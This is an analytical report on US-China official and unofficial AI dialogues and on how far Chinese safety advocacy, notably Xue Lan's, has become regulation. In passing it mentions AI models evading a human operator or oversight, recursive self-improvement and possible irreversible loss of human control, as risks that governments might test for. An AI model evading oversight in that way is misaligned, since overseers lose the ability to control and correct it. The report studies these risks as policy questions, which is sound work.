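In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI. The talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Hass called the talks "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

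The two governments did reach one agreement later that year, on maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. They then held no formal discussion of AI risks for about two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart government talks on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on 19 May. China listed the dialogue as a formal result of the summit. The United States at first issued no matching statement, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready.

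Bessent thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade consultations in the United States. "First" must mean the first within the trade consultations, since the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports no result from the AI dialogue.

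Xi's state visit to Washington that same week produced more. Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to make the dialogue ongoing, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "Super Intelligence" is just the Trump administration's preferred term for AI and does not indicate how advanced the systems under discussion are.

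On 10 November Bessent said he hoped to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. Ten days later, back from Shenzhen, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. This is so far the American account of the leaders' conversation, and it is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of talks that Xinhua had announced for November.

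So the official talks have produced a promise of an incident channel and a principle about military AI, but no public commitment on testing frontier models or on loss of control, the two subjects that Xue and the IDAIS signatories most want governments to take up.

### Did unofficial dialogue contribute?

Experts discussed all three of the governments' agreements before the leaders reached them.

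| Idea | Experts | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Brookings–CISS teams, by early 2024 | Agreement later in 2024 |
| Human involvement in other military uses of AI | Brookings–CISS teams, by early 2024 | Trump and Xi, November 2026, by Bessent's account |
| A channel for AI incidents | Xiao, in articles of May and September 2026 | Trump and Xi, September 2026 |

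This is the best evidence that Track II affected Track I, but it is not very strong. All three ideas are fairly obvious. Governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and officials could have decided without a think tank's help that a machine should not start a nuclear war. Better evidence would be an official who credited the dialogue, or a government paper that used its wording. When Hass asked Edelman how he would answer people cynical about Track II, Edelman explained what such talks are for but did not name a policy that had come from one.

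The Geneva meeting is evidence against unofficial dialogue having a large effect on official talks. Brookings and CISS had met at least nine times by then, and a few weeks earlier Hass and Kahl had published a list of subjects for the officials to discuss, including attacks on critical infrastructure and dangerous pathogens. The two governments still arrived expecting different conversations. Either the experts' preparation did not reach the people who set the agenda, or those people had other priorities.

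During the gap that followed, experts kept meeting. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a contest essay, argues that joint research on governance intensified while cooperation between the governments broke down. That might have made it easier to restart official talks. But the two presidents restarted them, and Bessent's explanation at the time was about who might get hold of the new models. The available record shows only that unofficial talks kept people and proposals ready.

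None of this evidence connects Xue to a particular agreement. When he raised the idea of a notification channel in his October article, Trump and Xi had already agreed on one for incidents.

### AI safety in parallel

If neither side trusts the other or can bind it, it may be better to aim for less than a binding agreement. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". He doubts that binding agreements "with real teeth" are possible now, and would treat one as a bonus.

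Under his proposal, each country would do most of the work alone. It would test its models, build safeguards and write rules because its own security requires them, regardless of what the other country does.

The two countries would share warnings of new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities in AI models, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator. Americans have done more technical research on frontier safety, while China has more experience running a regulatory system, including compulsory registration and testing of models. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from that system without copying its censorship. Official talks would handle the sensitive material, and Track II dialogues would handle the rest.

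He accepts that instructions for testing an ability can come close to instructions for building it. He judges a technique by whether it helps safety much more than capability. If it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. This position is somewhat more permissive than that of Guest and Williams, whose low-risk list includes tests of whether a model can evade oversight but not tests of whether it can design pathogens.

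The plan needs less trust because neither country's safety work depends on the other keeping a promise. Sheehan gives the example of Chinese officials who say they take some risk "very seriously". Americans should not simply believe them, but a long technical conversation usually shows whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. The Americans gain confidence in the Chinese side's understanding, which they can combine with their own analysis of China's interests. Closely connected experts are also useful here, since they can show what their side knows even when nobody can verify its intentions.

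Sheehan would not let either side bargain over safety and chips together. If Chinese officials came only to get export controls loosened, as they reportedly did in Geneva, he would leave the talks. Holding September's AI talks inside a trade negotiation makes it harder to keep the two issues separate, although Bessent's stated plan to compare testing methods is close to what Sheehan recommends.

The main weakness of Sheehan's approach is that understanding a risk does not make a government act on it. Two countries could both understand the risk of losing control of AI and still race, each afraid that the other would not slow down. Sheehan admits that understanding does not guarantee action and that his approach may not be enough. The approach also leaves the most important decisions to domestic regulators, so its value in China depends on whether Beijing makes its developers test for the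 dangers that Chinese experts describe abroad.

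## Have his safety commitments become Chinese regulation?

Xue's safety commitments have not so far become binding regulation in China. The country already requires companies to assess many AI services before the public can use them, but these assessments mainly concern content security, which means keeping politically or socially forbidden material out of AI output. Xue and the other signatories in Shanghai wanted mandatory tests for more extreme dangers. No published Chinese rule appears to require developers to run such tests before releasing a frontier model.

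China's voluntary standards have moved much closer to what Xue says abroad. Whether that is a success depends on how much one expects from voluntary rules. Xue has a theory of regulation in which they are a sensible way to start.

### How an idea becomes a rule

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, worked backwards from finished regulations to find out where their provisions came from. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers:

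1. Something changes in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT.
2. Xi's priorities and party ideology determine whether the change counts as a problem, and of what kind.
3. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue about solutions, in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas".
4. Party and state bodies write the rule.

Ideas can move back and forth between these layers several times. For example, officials began work on the 2021 regulation of recommendation algorithms because they worried about who controlled online news. Meanwhile, academics and journalists were documenting how algorithms endangered food delivery workers, and the final regulation included protections for those workers.

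Xue enters at the third layer, where Sheehan lists him among the notable scholars in these debates. Sheehan also says I-AIIG has written sophisticated reports on what China could learn from algorithm rules abroad. Scholars cannot contradict Xi's stated wishes, but as of 2023 Xi did not seem to be managing AI rules in detail, which left scholars more room than they have on most political subjects.

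Xue could also influence regulation while government bodies are drafting it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, drafted the first binding AI rules, often with help from experts at think tanks attached to other ministries. But Xue's committee advises the Ministry of Science and Technology, which did not sign the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms or the 2022 rules on deepfakes, though it joined the CAC and five other bodies in issuing the 2023 measures on generative AI. His committee post therefore tied him to a ministry with less influence over these rules than the CAC, although the CAC may have consulted him privately.

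Analysts disagree about how much scholars influence policy. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, argues that senior academics have a stronger voice in policy in China than in the United States, because they fill the government's advisory bodies and Chinese executives are less able to shape the debate. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that many academic discussions "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". Both could be right, and neither assesses Xue specifically.

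### The record since 2021

| Date | Measure | Issuer | Binding? | Catastrophic risk? | Xue's documented part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms | National AI governance expert committee | No | Partly: demands human control | Chaired the committee |
| July 2023 | Generative AI measures | CAC and six other bodies | Yes | Not the focus, which is content | None known |
| December 2024, updated 2025 | Company safety commitments | AI Industry Alliance | No | Partly | None known |
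| October 2025 | Revised Cybersecurity Law | National legislature's standing committee | Yes | Only general language on AI risk | None known |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | National cybersecurity standards committee | No | Yes, including loss of control | None known |
| November 2026 | Promise of faster AI legislation | Planning agency | No | Not specified | None known |

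The ethical norms are the best example of a text Xue helped produce that the leadership later echoed. In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which repeated the norms' requirement for human control almost word for word. Sheehan concludes that top leaders had endorsed a principle from one ministry's soft law.

This may be a success for the committee. But Xi had already called in 2018 for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. Sheehan thinks leaders who used such phrases then were more concerned with national control of the technology than with its technical safety, so the 2021 wording did add something. The initiative is also a set of diplomatic principles and does not require any company to test a model.

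The 2023 generative AI measures do bind companies. The CAC's draft in April required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", which developers of chatbots could hardly guarantee. Regulators relaxed the final version in July and called for equal emphasis on development and safety. They kept a requirement for safety evaluations, but Singer and colleagues describe these as focused primarily on preventing politically sensitive content. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a "safety evaluation" in a Chinese rule need not have anything to do with the dangers Xue warns about.)

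The company commitments come closer to addressing those dangers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures, and one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed. The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, then produced a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The alliance updated it in 2025, but it is still voluntary. Singer and colleagues count the commitments as a victory for China's safety advocates as a group.

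China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Singer on "a surprising consensus" about safeguards among leading developers in both countries, but warns against reading too much into it. The party wants AI to be a source of national strength, which constrains what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and some of what the state calls safety would look unsafe in a freer society. That warning is fair, especially about content rules, but a Chinese test of whether AI models help people make bioweapons could still be useful.

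The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has more legal weight than anything else in the table. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. Regulators could later base stricter rules on it, but the article itself does not set a test that developers must pass.

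### How close the voluntary standards come

The official guidance closest to Xue's warnings comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) described the first version as non-binding, and later versions seem to be as well. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

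The third version goes further. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes preventing loss of control among its five principles. In the preface, the committee warns that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. Xue had told *People's Daily* much the same thing six weeks earlier.

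However, the framework makes promoting AI innovation and development the first priority. Other state-linked experts are also less worried than Xue. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

### Are tests for catastrophic risk compulsory?

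Existing testing seems largely optional. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs state-backed evaluations. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for this year's round, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that it has extended its safety benchmark, a standard set of tests, to frontier risks. A regulator could make those tests compulsory fairly easily, since China already has a registry and procedures for checking AI services.

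Officials have also begun building a new safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations (false statements by a model) as examples of the problems the benchmark addresses. These, however, are much more ordinary problems than a model that evades its developers.

Companies publish little about their own safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match published safety results to only 31 specific models (3.6 percent), and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately, but outsiders cannot check unpublished results.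 The total must also include many minor releases, so the 3.6 percent figure probably overstates the gap for the most capable models.

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called in September for China to swiftly set up a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks. He evidently thinks the current system is inadequate.

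The promised AI law could change this. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the agency would speed up work on basic, comprehensive AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no dedicated national AI law. According to Ifeng's article on China's AI "safety valve", Wang also wants developers to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, with transition periods to ease the burden on companies. Neither account mentions compulsory tests for catastrophic risk.

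The government has made such promises before. The State Council announced in June 2023 that preparations for an AI law would begin that year, and Sheehan thought a draft might appear by 2024. On 31 July 2026, the planning agency also promised to speed up the law, TMTPost reported. The November announcement is therefore fairly weak evidence that a law is close, and even weaker evidence of what it will require.

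China can regulate quickly when officials consider a harm urgent. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a recent regulation on AI companions that centres on protecting children. Extreme risks may have seemed less urgent to officials. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

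### CnAISDA as a test case

Xue helped to build CnAISDA, so its work is one sign of whether his warnings have had an effect at home. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China abroad. It did not test models and appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development" and its Chinese name reverses the order, perhaps to emphasise safety to foreigners and development at home.

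Some of CnAISDA's members do test models. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have tested them on subjects ranging from China's national image to whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good these evaluations were. They expected CnAISDA to matter mostly by giving such members more influence.

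They also suggested treating the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The result was mixed. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The conference also released a global action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found it unclear how anyone would implement them.

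Since then, most of the visible domestic progress has come from other bodies. TC260 has set up an AI safety working group and strengthened its framework, and CAICT has broadened its tests. There is still no public sign that CnAISDA has its own staff or budget, or any power to test a company's model. In 2024 Sheehan wrote that creating a Chinese counterpart to the British and American institutes would be a strong signal of concern about frontier safety. CnAISDA is nominally that counterpart, but it lacks the testing that was central to those institutes.

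MIRI is more hopeful. In its July 2026 memo, it counts CnAISDA as a promising sign too, although it dates the association's founding to June 2025 instead of February. It also quotes Xi's Shanghai speech, which called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". The memo is good evidence that Chinese leaders are willing to talk about the danger, as MIRI set out to show. But it collects statements and cites no domestic rule that makes developers act on them, so it does not contradict Singer and colleagues.

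Concordia AI published the latest edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China* on 14 July 2026, before Framework 3.0 and the November promise. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, has since reported that China's AI regulator flagged loss of control and biological risks. The newsletter also announced results from Concordia AI's own monitoring of frontier models, which found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. If that is right, voluntary measures are making the least progress on the risk that worries Xue most.

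### Agile governance

Xue could reply that soft rules are the right place to start. He advocates "agile governance", under which regulators act quickly and imperfectly, work with companies and revise the rules as they learn. The World Economic Forum was already promoting the term in 2018, and his committee made it one of its eight principles for AI in 2019. TC260 now lists it as a principle too, and Wang's promise of regular reviews and prompt changes to outdated provisions follows the same approach.

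There is a good case for delaying binding rules. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood few of the technical details, so a detailed law written then would probably have been bad. Tests for loss of control are also immature, and a compulsory test that doesn't work could give false assurance. Chinese policy advisers often cite a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and this view makes them wary of rules that might slow companies down.

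The approach worked for the generative AI measures. The CAC finished its deepfake rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, and soon decided they were insufficient. It had drafted new rules by April 2023 and finished a milder version by July. Companies faced some confusion, but the regulator corrected its mistakes within months.

But some mistakes can't be corrected. A regulator can tighten the rules after a chatbot gives false answers, and the company can fix the product. If a company publishes the weights of a model that helps people make a pathogen, though, nobody can recall every copy. Xue himself signed a warning about an "irreversible" loss of human control, and regulators who wait for that to happen will have no chance to revise their rules.

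Agile governance is also compatible with binding rules. The deepfake and generative AI rules were both binding, and the CAC still revised its approach quickly. China could require a few basic tests for catastrophic risk now and improve them every year, which would fit both Xue's theory and the statements he has signed. His theory therefore supports imperfect rules better than it supports having no compulsory tests.

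### Did he influence the privacy law?

Even when China adopts a rule that Xue has asked for, it is hard to know whether he made a difference. In 2020 he called for better rules on data privacy, and in August 2021 China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law, the country's first comprehensive privacy law. The timing alone might suggest that he deserves some of the credit.

But the legislature's standing committee had put the law on its five-year plan in September 2018, among the bills it considered most ready, and it published a first draft in October 2020. Xue was calling for something officials had already decided to do. His support may have helped the bill along, and he may have advised on it privately before 2018, but the timing gives no reason to think he caused it.

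He could still have influenced the details. Showing that would require finding a specific proposal he made before the relevant draft and tracing it into the text, as Sheehan did with the delivery workers. Without such a match, the privacy law is better evidence that Xue agreed with the government than that he persuaded it.
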